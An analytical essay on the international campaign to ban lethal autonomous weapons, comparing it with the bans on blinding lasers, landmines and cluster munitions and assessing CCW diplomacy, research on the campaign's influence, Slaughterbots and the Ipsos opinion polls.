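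The United States had opposed a ban on blinding lasers, but it adopted a national policy of not using them and became a leading supporter. France and Germany proposed to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, while the United States and Britain wanted to cover only weapons designed to blind people permanently. The American position prevailed in a closed meeting, and states adopted the protocol in October 1995. It let armies keep their other lasers, including those that might blind someone by accident.

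The CCW can ban a weapon if the strongest opponent changes its mind, which is easier when that country has little to lose from the ban. The United States has instead become more opposed to a ban on autonomous weapons, as its General Assembly votes show.

Landmines needed a much larger public campaign, because armies had used them for generations and considered them legal, defensive and indispensable. Six NGOs launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Under Jody Williams, it had grown to 600 NGOs in more than 40 countries by 1996, according to *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017). The ICRC and several NGOs collected data from field hospitals that showed how many people mines were injuring and in how many countries. Campaigners showed photographs of people who had lost limbs, calculated the cost of clearing fields and caring for survivors, and published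 studies that cast doubt on the mines' military value. They also effectively presented civilians as the most likely victims, though Rosert and Sauer note that they did so "despite data to the contrary".

President Clinton called in 1994 for the eventual elimination of landmines, but the CCW's first Review Conference only tightened the existing rules and distinguished "dumb" from "smart" mines. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, then announced a separate negotiation, which began in 1996. Only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority. All other governments could attend as observers, like the NGOs. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States came and tried to weaken the text but had no veto. During the negotiations, Princess Diana visited partly cleared minefields in Angola and Bosnia. States signed the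 treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, after 14 months of negotiation.

Rosert and Sauer mention cluster munitions only in passing, but the case is directly relevant to how many states need to support a ban at the outset. At the end of the CCW's Third Review Conference in 2006, Sweden presented a declaration that only 25 states supported. Norway still invited governments to Oslo to negotiate a ban, though some feared that too few would accept. But the 25 included several European middle powers, support was growing, and the negotiations produced a convention in 2008.

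### Why autonomy is harder to ban

Each of the earlier bans covered a recognisable kind of object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and a crew can use for one task but not the next. A drone that picks its own target may look identical to one flown by a remote pilot. This makes it hard to stigmatise autonomous weapons, because campaigners can't easily draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable ones, and they have no iconic photograph to print on a leaflet.

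Autonomous weapons also leave no characteristic injury. Surgeons can recognise landmine injuries, and eye doctors can recognise laser injuries. But autonomous weapons kill with ordinary explosives or bullets, so nobody can tell from the wound whether a person or a machine chose the target. Even if these weapons killed thousands of people, campaigners could not collect the kind of hospital data that supported the case against mines.

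Legal arguments based on what autonomous weapons cannot do become weaker as the technology improves. Campaigners against landmines could say that a mine will never distinguish a child from a soldier, but an autonomous weapon might. Some uses of autonomous weapons are probably lawful already, such as sending a Harpy after an air defence radar in an empty desert. Rosert and Sauer point out that even opponents accept that lawful uses exist, though few, and that better technology may one day allow these weapons to comply with the law at least as well as remotely operated ones.

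Horowitz and Macdonald had given a similar warning three years earlier. They thought the Campaign shared the strengths of the landmine campaign it was modeled on, including strong leadership, media attention and access to diplomats at the UN. But they named three differences that would make a ban harder: autonomous weapons had no agreed definition, had no known victims, and might be very useful. They thought the last difference was potentially the most important. By the 1990s the major armies had better ways than mines to slow an advancing enemy, except perhaps in Korea, so a ban met fairly weak resistance. Autonomous weapons might stop a swarm of missiles or keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio link, and a state that gave them up could face an opponent that had not.

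In 2017, Horowitz and Macdonald expected that states would have to agree on a definition of the weapons before they could agree on a ban, whereas the landmine ban came before the definition. The Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a characterisation of the weapons in September 2026, but two months later the Review Conference would not open treaty negotiations. The lack of an agreed definition was evidently not the only obstacle, and it may never have been the main one.

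Their point about casualties is harder to assess. Stop Killer Robots now reports that armies are deploying the weapons in places such as Ukraine, while activists in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describe a few independent strikes and no widespread rollout. In either case, proving what the machine decided remains a problem. Military value has held up best as an explanation. AP described both Russia and the United States as leading developers of AI weapons and said they want fewer restrictions.

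### What two successes can prove

Rosert and Sauer chose lasers and landmines because people in the debate kept citing them and because the two bans succeeded by different routes. They write that their method cannot rank the components of a strategy or identify a combination that is enough for success.

Both completed cases in the comparison were successes, so it cannot show whether some other campaign had gatekeepers' support, a frightening injury and a committed lead state and still failed. Autonomous weapons also differ from landmines in nearly every respect, which makes it impossible to tell which difference held the campaign back. The campaign's method did not fit its subject, but the claim that a better-fitting campaign would have got further is an inference, since nobody has run one.

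The earlier campaigners also worked in a more favourable period. After the Cold War, governments paid more attention to the safety of individuals and less to the defence of borders, which helped people to see mines as a threat to civilians. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1989 to avoid dangerous military activities, including the use of blinding lasers. In 2026, diplomats were trying to restrict autonomous weapons while Russia, the state that objected most, was fighting a war in Europe. Perhaps no wording or forum would have persuaded Russia to agree.

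### The three recommendations since 2020

Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to argue from human dignity, to call for a requirement of human control instead of a ban, and to press the CCW's member states to vote.

According to the dignity argument, a machine that selects a person to kill treats that person as an object, however accurate it is, so better sensors do not answer the objection. Rosert and Sauer expected the public to react more viscerally to this argument than to one about law. It has had some success outside the negotiations, where Pope Leo XIV, for example, has urged quick action on AI weapons. The coalition's demand to prohibit weapons that target people also fits it. In Geneva, however, the argument has done badly, since the September report contains neither that prohibition nor the drafts' reference to ethical considerations.

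By contrast, the legal argument that Rosert and Sauer thought might become obsolete is reflected in the report's restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. This is probably because governments give up little by accepting such restrictions, since the law already prohibits those uses. A rule based on dignity would forbid something that current law allows, so a state that wants to keep its options has a strong reason to block it. The dignity argument may be sound, but it is poorly suited to a forum in which Russia and the United States must both agree.

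The advice on human control has held up much better. States can adopt a duty to keep people in control without listing every machine that counts as a killer robot. The Campaign had begun to move toward this approach by 2019. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that the text states discussed in early 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The September report kept the idea, and the United States told the November conference that the subject had come up in talks that week between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

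Some of this agreement commits states to very little. Russia also endorses human control, provided that each state decides what it means. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warned that as the talks focused increasingly on compliance with existing law, the broader importance of meaningful human control "risks being downplayed". Rosert and Sauer's wording spread, but states did not adopt the legal duty the pair wanted.

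Rosert and Sauer's proposal to contest the consensus rule has made no progress. They were right that the CCW does not strictly require consensus and that its members could in theory vote. But a government that would lose a vote can object to holding it, and most delegations have been unwilling to force one. In November 2026 the delegations wrote consensus into the new mandate. The three recommendations depended on one another more than Rosert and Sauer acknowledged, because the CCW could adopt a dignity-based ban only if its members first agreed to outvote the states that opposed it.

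### Belfield's forecast

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was more hopeful in early 2020. In *Activism by the AI Community*, a wider survey of activism among AI researchers, he judged that the Campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns "at similar stages" (Belfield 2020). He did not explain the comparison, but he added that the lack of data on humanitarian harm might continue to limit the case for a ban.

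Belfield's judgement was already too generous if he was comparing the campaigns by age, since the Campaign was almost seven years old and the landmine campaign had won its treaty after five. He may have meant the stage a negotiation had reached, which is easier to defend. About 30 CCW members supported a ban on autonomous weapons in 2020, slightly more than the 25 that had backed Sweden's declaration on cluster munitions before Norway stepped in.

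Rosert and Sauer looked at the same 30 states a few months later and were discouraged. Most were from the global South, Austria was the only EU member, and Canada and Norway, which had led the earlier efforts, were fairly quiet. The disagreement is about whether to judge support by the number of states or by which states they are. So far the pessimists have been right. The cluster munitions ban came two years after the declaration, but there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons more than six years after Belfield wrote. A campaign with good odds can still fail, so one disappointing result cannot refute the forecast, but if it implied anything about speed, it was clearly wrong about that.

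### Would another forum have produced a treaty?

The landmine and cluster munition bans followed much the same course. A CCW Review Conference disappointed the supporters of a ban, a middle power invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW, and a treaty followed within about two years. The 2021 Review Conference also disappointed supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons, but they stayed in the CCW for another five years and were disappointed again. The CCW has adopted no new law to regulate weapons in 30 years, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("The killer robots are already here"), a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting.

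Leaving the CCW in 2021 probably would not have worked. Rosert and Sauer had set out the conditions for a successful change of forum a year earlier. Theory suggests that about a third of all states, including some influential ones, must support a new norm before others start to follow. Each of the earlier bans also had a government willing to lead, and there was broad agreement on a landmine ban by the time those talks left the CCW. The Campaign had a small group of supporters and no government leading the effort.

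In 2026, Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, about twice the one-third threshold. The seven governments that proposed negotiations in November formed the kind of alliance between Western and Southern states that Rosert and Sauer could not find in 2020. If one of them invited the others to a conference with two-thirds voting, the conference would probably produce a treaty. But the seven asked the CCW to negotiate, whereas Canada had asked states to negotiate a landmine ban outside it. The Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters in March that there was a risk that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW could not agree (Le Poidevin).

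The United States, Russia and Israel would be very unlikely to join a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Non-nuclear states and a global coalition of NGOs produced a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Campaigners could similarly achieve a binding treaty on autonomous weapons without changing how the main producers arm themselves.

#### The landmine treaty and countries outside it

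Supporters of a venue shift can answer that the landmine treaty influenced governments that never signed it. Rosert and Sauer cite the political scientist Adam Bower, who says the treaty has a "social power" over non-members. According to a review in E-International Relations, his finding in a later book, *Norms Without the Great Powers*, is more qualified. Several non-members partly adapted to the ban and support a complete prohibition at some future date, while others look for narrower legal arrangements that let them avoid it.

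The United States long seemed the best example of this influence. It never joined the treaty, but for decades it produced no new antipersonnel mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). It also paid more than any other country for humanitarian mine clearance. When President Biden sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, his administration presented the decision as a "limited exception" to its policy, which suggests that officials still felt pressure from the norm.

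However, governments may show this sort of restraint because they no longer need a weapon, and the treaty then gets the credit. In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues tested a version of this explanation in countries where Geneva Call, an NGO, was asking rebel groups to sign their own pledge against mines. In a simple comparison, governments that had joined the treaty were less likely to use mines. But a government's reputation suffers if the rebels renounce mines and it does not, so the rebels' decision affects whether the government joins. Once Gleditsch and colleagues accounted for the rebels' decisions, the treaty's apparent effect on governments disappeared.

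By contrast, they found that the pledge did restrain rebel groups, but the effect became visible only after the same kind of correction. The study covers a limited set of countries with civil conflicts, up to 2009, and it measures the use of mines, not the size of stockpiles. Sceptics have also argued that most members had no mines to give up when they joined. That is hard to reconcile with Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Some were no doubt old and unwanted, but a government that has destroyed its stock cannot quickly return to using mines.

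#### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The landmine treaty faced a harder test when some members decided that they needed mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026). Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028.

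All five countries border Russia, which is not a member. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?") attributes Finland's decision to several causes, including political changes in Finland and the United States, but gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. Polish politicians made a similar case. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, deputy head of the parliament's defence committee, said that Ukraine had used almost three million mines on its border at the start of the invasion and had significantly delayed the Russians, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. She argued that any future war would bring mines to Polish soil, whether or not Poland used its own.

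Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not permit withdrawal during an armed conflict. In July 2025 it announced instead that it would "suspend" the treaty, a step the other members rejected as unlawful. It has since produced and used new mines, including some delivered by drone. In December 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on the use of mines and let commanders decide where to lay certain types, Abramson reported. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes evidence from the Landmine Monitor that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026.

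The landmine treaty still has 162 members after Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined, and 157 of them report that they hold no stocks, according to Human Rights Watch. No member left for more than 25 years after it entered into force. But this record supports Horowitz and Macdonald's argument about military value, because the ban held while armies regarded mines as dispensable, and governments withdrew when they feared a neighbour that had never accepted it.

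A treaty on autonomous weapons would face that difficulty from the start. Armies already want these weapons, and a treaty without Russia would require Russia's neighbours to forgo a weapon that Russia could still build. Countries far from any front might comply for decades, and the treaty might make the weapons less respectable elsewhere. But the landmine case gives less reason to expect that it would restrain a government that believes it needs the weapons to survive.

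#### A vote inside the convention

In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots described how governments could start negotiations without consensus and without leaving the CCW. It preferred an agreed mandate but told governments that starting mattered more than the choice of forum. If consensus failed, they could use Article 8 of the convention, which lets any state or group of states send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal to negotiate a protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65) agrees, he must convene a conference open to every state, including those outside the CCW.

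A majority of parties can convene a conference, and on paper the 70 that had said by September they were ready to negotiate are enough. But many of them may have meant negotiations that Russia and the United States would attend. It is also unsettled how the conference would adopt a text. If it kept the CCW's practice of consensus, Russia could attend and object there too. If it voted, the result might look much like the Ottawa treaty, with the same governments absent despite a UN invitation.

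## Studies and first-hand accounts of the campaign's influence

The evidence that the Campaign put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda is much stronger than the evidence that it shaped what states agreed afterwards. The best evidence comes from a political scientist who was following the issue before any large NGO took it up. Other scholars have analysed the Campaign's language, and several participants have written their own accounts. The participants want a treaty and have tied their reputations to getting one, so their admissions of failure are more credible than their claims of success.

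### From expert warnings to the UN

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to explain why advocacy organisations take up some causes and ignore others. For her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she followed several cases from 2007, including autonomous weapons. She had already watched the issue make no progress for years, so she was less likely to make the campaign's rise look inevitable than a scholar who started from its later fame and worked backwards.

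She summarises the case in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. Experts had been warning about the weapons since 2004, but advocacy organisations virtually ignored their warnings until Human Rights Watch published its report in 2012. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee. Thirty NGOs came to a conference in London before the launch in April 2013, and 29 organisations had formally joined by mid-May. The experts' arguments had not changed much, but the other organisations had apparently been waiting for a large one to endorse them.

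Carpenter also asks why humanitarian campaigners chose a weapon that did not yet exist and that the public had barely heard of. They could have tried to ban depleted uranium munitions, which people blamed for harming thousands, or remotely piloted drones, which were already controversial. Campaigners evidently did not choose based on the number of victims or the level of public interest. Because Carpenter also studies neglected causes, her explanation is better supported than Rosert and Sauer's comparison, which drew only on successful bans.

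The dates complicate Carpenter's account, however. Article 36, a much smaller organisation, had called for a ban eight months before the report, and the founding NGOs had set up the coalition a month before it. Wareham, the Campaign's first coordinator, recalls in *Passing the Baton* that Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to the meeting where they founded the coalition. So the report cannot have persuaded the founding NGOs to join. Human Rights Watch probably mattered more for bringing them together, which still fits Carpenter's view that the others would not act without it.

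Matthew Bolton and Caitlin Mitchell have written about ICRAC's members as scientists who became activists. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigners Kit* (2020) similarly credits roboticists and AI experts with raising the alarm first. That account is slightly flattering, since the 2004 article was by two physicists and two of ICRAC's four founders were philosophers. The Campaign had a reason to tell the story this way, because a warning carries more authority when it comes from the people who build robots.

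Some links in the chain from these warnings to the UN have much better evidence than others.

| Link | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Experts warn about the weapons, 2004 to 2009 | Their published articles and ICRAC's founding statement | Very little |
| NGOs contact the experts, by early 2012 | The founders' history, which names who approached whom | Why the NGOs became interested then |
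| Seven NGOs form a coalition, October 2012 | Matching accounts from ICRAC and Human Rights Watch | Very little |
| The NGOs' work reaches the UN rapporteur, by April 2013 | Heyns referred to Human Rights Watch's definition | Whether he would have written much the same report without it |
| CCW states agree to hold talks, November 2013 | The order of events | What persuaded each government |

The November 2013 decision to hold talks matters most, but the evidence that the Campaign influenced it is the weakest. It came less than seven months after the Campaign's launch, and every CCW party had to accept it, including those that later blocked a treaty. It may have come so quickly because the Campaign was very persuasive, or because governments were willing to talk anyway.

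Participants' recollections do not settle how much influence the campaign had. In Issues in Science and Technology, Stuart Russell says that concern about accidental attacks on civilians helped to bring about the first CCW discussion. He traces that concern to Heyns's 2013 UN report and says that Human Rights Watch's report followed from it, but Human Rights Watch published about five months earlier. Russell himself recalls the organisation emailing him about children with toy guns in February 2013, before Heyns had finished his report. The error is small, but the order of events matters for judging who influenced whom.

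### The argument that fear backfired

Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek, of Charles University in Prague, think the Campaign succeeded in frightening people and that this hurt its chances of winning a ban. In *When stigmatization does not work* (2023), they use the theory of "securitisation", which describes how people turn an issue into a security matter by presenting it as an existential threat that calls for emergency measures. They say advocates "over-securitise" an issue when they make it seem far more urgent than a debate among experts would suggest.

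They thought part of the trouble was that too many people spoke for the cause, and that the message became inconsistent as scientists, officials, companies and journalists joined in. Human Rights Watch's definition of killer robots included a machine that attacks only radars, while Amnesty International's required human targets. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, said that killer robots did not yet exist, while another advocacy website said they were already here. Advocates also disagreed about whether the weapons had to use AI.

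The other problem was grafting, or linking a new cause to existing concerns, which had worked well for opponents of cluster munitions. Advocates likened autonomous weapons to blinding lasers and called them weapons of mass destruction. They also drew on fears of biased algorithms and of AI turning against people, and newspapers ran pictures of the Terminator. Each comparison made the weapons more alarming but made the threat harder to define.

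Solovyeva and Hynek reached these conclusions through discourse analysis. They collected statements and images from advocates, officials and the press, then looked for shared themes and contradictions. They considered their material representative but acknowledged that it was not exhaustive. It is enough to show that advocates contradicted one another, but not how often they did so or whether it changed any government's position.

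These accounts come closest to evidence of an effect in their descriptions of how governments replied. Russia argued in 2017 that the main problem was the lack of working samples of the weapons. China said in 2018 that states should discuss technical characteristics first, since there was no agreed definition and many countries thought the weapons did not exist. In 2020 Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, accused activists of using imagery of Skynet, the malevolent computer system in the *Terminator* films, to provoke an emotional reaction. All three governments found weaknesses in the Campaign's message and used them. But a government that did not want a treaty could have asked for a definition even if the Campaign had used calmer language.

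Later events count against the theory. The characterisation that states agreed on in 2026 did not lead to treaty negotiations. The coalition had long since stopped asking for a comprehensive ban when the United States began voting against the General Assembly's resolutions, after 2024. If alarming language had been the main obstacle, a milder demand should have helped. Solovyeva and Hynek recommend an expert debate that aims for the lowest common denominator, but the Group has held roughly that kind of debate since 2017 and has produced no binding law.

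It is also unclear how far the Campaign was to blame for the Terminator imagery. The coalition chose to put "killer robots" in its name, but Solovyeva and Hynek note that campaigners tried to get rid of the imagery. In the 2013 launch statement, Noel Sharkey said that killer robots were not "self-willed" machines like the Terminator, and Russell later admitted that he had "failed miserably" to talk journalists out of using the picture.

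### From legality to "digital dehumanisation"

The Campaign at first argued mainly from the laws of war. *Countering Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Samen's thesis at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, found that it moved towards "digital dehumanisation" and intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages such as those linked to race and gender compound one another. Samen used frame analysis, a method from the study of social movements in which a researcher codes a group's texts for how they define a problem, whom they blame and what remedy they propose. Solovyeva and Hynek, by contrast, saw no substantial change in the Campaign's message over its first decade.

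Campaigners use the term "digital dehumanisation" for the reduction of people to data that machines then use to make decisions that harm them. It was a central theme when 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica in February 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023). Under this definition, a weapon that recognises a target by its heat signature and a program that wrongly rejects a benefit claim are both examples.

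The two studies can be reconciled, because a campaign can keep the same basic warning, that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, while changing the reasons it gives. Samen attributes the change to various events and factors, so the thesis is about what influenced the Campaign rather than whether the new argument persuaded anyone else. The new argument may have helped to recruit NGOs that work on technology and discrimination, as the coalition continued to grow. It probably helped less in Geneva, where diplomats narrowed the text to humanitarian law.

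### Open letters and *Slaughterbots*

Russell's memoir is the fullest account of how scientists tried to influence the talks. He is not a neutral source, since he helped start the 2015 letter, devised *Slaughterbots*, and belonged to a regional committee of Human Rights Watch, but he judges his own efforts harshly.

Stuart Russell addressed the CCW as an AI expert in 2015. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners were saying that autonomous weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years", while his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. He also thought campaigners were making a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental attacks on civilians. He doubted that moral arguments would move the most important governments, so he appealed to their self-interest. If nobody has to supervise each weapon, he argued, an attacker can launch a million at once, and small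 armed drones become cheap weapons of mass destruction that any country's enemies could buy. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 for a similar reason, after concluding that they would make the United States less secure.

The talk made Russell "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. He and his allies decided that presentations weren't enough, and in July 2015 they published a letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter drew signatures from 4,667 AI researchers, including most of the field's leaders, and almost 27,000 other people. The Financial Times also called for a ban.

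In August 2017 the heads of more than a hundred AI and robotics companies, among them Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, urged the UN to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. Some people who worried about AI were unimpressed. Bogosian responded on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good they can, that its community should not spend effort on stopping these weapons.

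The eight-minute film *Slaughterbots* followed in November. In it, an arms executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and student activists. Russell wanted to replace pictures of the Terminator with something more realistic, and he reports that the press gradually began using stills from the film instead. The film had over two million views on YouTube, and some of his AI colleagues thought the executive's presentation was real.

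It had less effect on the diplomacy. When Russell spoke at the CCW that month, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Campaigners themselves had used a very similar estimate two years earlier.

Neither letter can have put the weapons on the UN's agenda, because states had held two CCW meetings on them before the first letter and set up the Group of Governmental Experts before the second. The letters and the film might still have won over governments. Solovyeva and Hynek allow a rough check of this by listing the year in which each of 29 countries called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

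| Year | Countries newly calling for a ban | Scientists' and company leaders' efforts |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1 | |
| 2014 | 4 | |
| 2015 | 4 | Researchers' letter, July |
| 2016 | 10 | |
| 2017 | 3 | Company leaders' letter, August; *Slaughterbots*, November |
| 2018 | 5, plus China for use only | |
| 2019 | 2 | |

The number of countries calling for a ban jumped in the year after the researchers' letter. But nine of the ten countries that joined in 2016 were in Latin America, which looks more like regional diplomacy than the effect of a letter in English to the whole world. A Review Conference was also due that December, so governments had a reason to state their positions. No comparable jump followed the film, but the yearly counts are too small to rule out an effect. China's partial support in 2018 might be one, although China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons and not their development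 or production.

The influence of the coalition's later publicity is no easier to assess. Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots*, a profile in the coalition's own words, calls the documentary *Immoral Code* "incredibly successful" and cites more than 150,000 views on YouTube and screenings in over 20 countries. These figures measure the size of the film's audience, but not whether it included anyone who writes a delegation's instructions.

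By late 2019 Russell was trying a quieter approach. Max Tegmark invited a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. They considered a ban that would set a minimum size and explosive payload, so that armies could keep autonomous submarines and tanks but not swarms of tiny drones. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thought such a ban would be better than nothing, though it would accept that machines may decide whom to kill. States did not take up the idea. In 2022 he concluded that policy advocacy, public outreach and small expert meetings had "all yielded little progress so far".

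### The complaint about exaggeration

*Slaughterbots* also drew criticism from people who shared its makers' worries about AI. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk*, Aguirre (2020) defended the Future of Life Institute's work on autonomous weapons to effective altruists, because he believed some of them were sceptical of it. A critic named Oliver replied on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in AI safety debate. He objected to the institute's "viral campaigns with satirical videos" and to blog posts with strong rhetoric and little nuanced analysis. He said that past participants in the field had often slid into "deception, exaggeration and adversarial discourse norms" and had lost much of his trust. He feared that officials would be less inclined to believe the same people if they later asked for laws on more powerful AI.

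Aguirre's replies dealt mostly with whether a treaty was worth having. Oliver thought that most regulation did more harm than good and that nobody had shown this case to be an exception. Aguirre answered that the proper comparison was with arms control agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which in his view had made the world more stable without harming industry. He also argued that doing nothing was not neutral, because armies would adopt some policy on autonomous weapons anyway, and he thought that policy was unlikely to be better without the involvement of groups that understood the dangers. These are reasonable answers about regulation, but they don't settle whether the treaty's advocates were misleading.

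Oliver gave no example of a false statement, so his charge is hard to test, but there are some examples in the record. Wareham wrote in 2021 that there was now "widespread acknowledgement" that killer robots were a serious existential threat to humanity. She could cite only that nearly 100 countries had acknowledged the importance of human control over the use of force, which is a much milder position. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to become an existential risk, though it describes conditions in which they could cause a global catastrophe, including drones that cost less than a dollar each and defences that lag behind.

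The film *Slaughterbots* dramatised a possible future, which is legitimate, but it left out the defences against its drones. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in December 2017 that chicken wire would stop them and that governments were already working on other defences. Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and a colleague replied that such weapons could still plausibly become a means of mass killing.

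Advocates also erred in the other direction. Their estimate of 20 to 30 years was far too long, at least if Russell's colleagues were right about what engineers could already build. A campaign that was only exaggerating would be unlikely to place the danger so far off. The campaign's claims seem to have been more uneven than systematically inflated, and there is no sign that this lost it the support of any government that would otherwise have backed a treaty. There is better evidence that it hurt the campaign's reputation among people like Oliver.

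### What would have happened without the Campaign

Wareham's account contains the best evidence that states might have taken up the issue anyway. She writes that the Campaign soon found it was "pushing on an open door". Officials, including serving military officers, asked where the Campaign had been, and she learned of fierce arguments inside the Pentagon about replacing soldiers with machines. She had good reason to emphasise how hard the Campaign's task was, so this admission is fairly credible. Directive 3000.09 also shows that the Pentagon was writing its own rules before the Campaign's public launch.

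But a defence ministry can write its own rules without wanting to discuss them with its rivals. Experts had warned about the weapons for eight years, and governments had held no international talks. The CCW agreed to hold talks 13 months after seven NGOs formed a coalition. Growing military investment in AI may explain part of this, because it worried the NGOs and the officials at the same time. It less easily explains the timing of the talks, or why they were about a possible ban from the start.

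States would probably have taken up the subject within a few years even without the Campaign, since the CCW exists to consider weapons of this kind. The discussion might then have stayed closer to what military lawyers wanted, such as how to test new weapons for compliance with existing law. The Campaign probably made the talks happen sooner and made a treaty one of the options.

The stronger case is that they would have stalled anyway, since Russia would have had the same veto and the same interest in the weapons. Even researchers who consider autonomous weapons dangerous doubt that a ban was ever achievable. In a presentation at a machine learning conference, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues say it would have been best if nobody had developed killer robots, but that they are now too numerous and too useful for states to give up. Like Horowitz and Macdonald, they think military usefulness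 makes a ban much harder to win.

Russell's experience supports the same conclusion. In 2015 he tried a different message on the delegations that mattered most, and they disliked it too. Critics of the Campaign usually suggest that a different message would have worked better. One talk is a small test of that idea, and the American and British positions may already have been fixed by then. But appeals to law, national security and compromise all failed against much the same opponents, so the wording is less likely to have been the main problem.

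The Campaign may well have helped to create the majority of governments that now wants negotiations, even though a few governments have vetoed them. Its own members disagree about how much that is worth. Wareham, describing what governments were willing to say, credited the Campaign "in large part" for changing how states saw the weapons. A year later, her colleagues at Human Rights Watch were describing what governments had agreed to do, and *An Agenda for Action* (2022) called the same period almost ten years of talk "with no tangible results". Human Rights Watch wanted to move the negotiations to another forum, so it had an interest in making the CCW look unproductive, and it gave no credit for the guiding principles of 2019.

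The campaign's influence on the agenda and its influence on the outcome need separate evidence. Dated documents and Carpenter's comparison with neglected causes are already good evidence that it influenced the agenda, and the papers of the governments that supported the 2013 mandate could strengthen the case. The most useful evidence about the outcome would be internal Russian and US government records that show whether officials ever considered accepting a treaty and what changed their minds.

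## Polls, survey experiments and public attention

The Campaign had a legal as well as a political reason to show that the public was on its side. Under the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war, the "dictates of public conscience" still apply where no treaty covers a weapon. Human Rights Watch appealed to the clause in *Losing Humanity* in 2012. Charli Carpenter then surveyed Americans and reported in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) that a majority disliked the weapons, as Human Rights Watch had supposed. Opposition in the survey was stronger among people with military ties than among the general public, and strongest among active-duty troops.

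### The polls the Campaign cited

The Campaign's main evidence came from the market research company Ipsos, which asked the same question in three waves. Ipsos told respondents that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. It explained how these weapons differ from today's drones and asked respondents how they felt about the use of such weapons in war.

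In late 2018, Ipsos polled 18,795 adults in 26 countries and found that 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*, 2019). Two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% that the weapons would be unaccountable and 45% that they might malfunction. Only 21% of opponents thought the weapons would be illegal, although the Campaign had at first argued mainly from the laws of war.

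The wording is fairly neutral, though it mentions a moral review and no possible benefit. Campaigners slightly overstated the result. Human Rights Watch announced in *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) that people opposed the "development" of the weapons, but Ipsos had asked only about their use. Governments take that distinction seriously. China, for example, had called for a ban on use alone.

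Each country counts about equally in the total, so India affects it no more than Hungary does. Weighting the countries by population would lower the figure to a little over half, because half of the Indian respondents were in favour. Ipsos also warned that the people on its online panels in ten countries, including China, India, Russia and Turkey, were richer and better connected than the general population.

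Average opposition had been 56% in January 2017. It was still 61% in the third wave, which covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries around the end of 2020, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). The three countries that joined in 2018 (Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands) also averaged about 61%, so they do not explain the rise. Some national results changed much more. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* reported 47% support in China and 69% opposition in Russia in the 2017 wave. By late 2018 those figures had fallen to 32% and 59%. Both changes were larger than sampling error would normally produce, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

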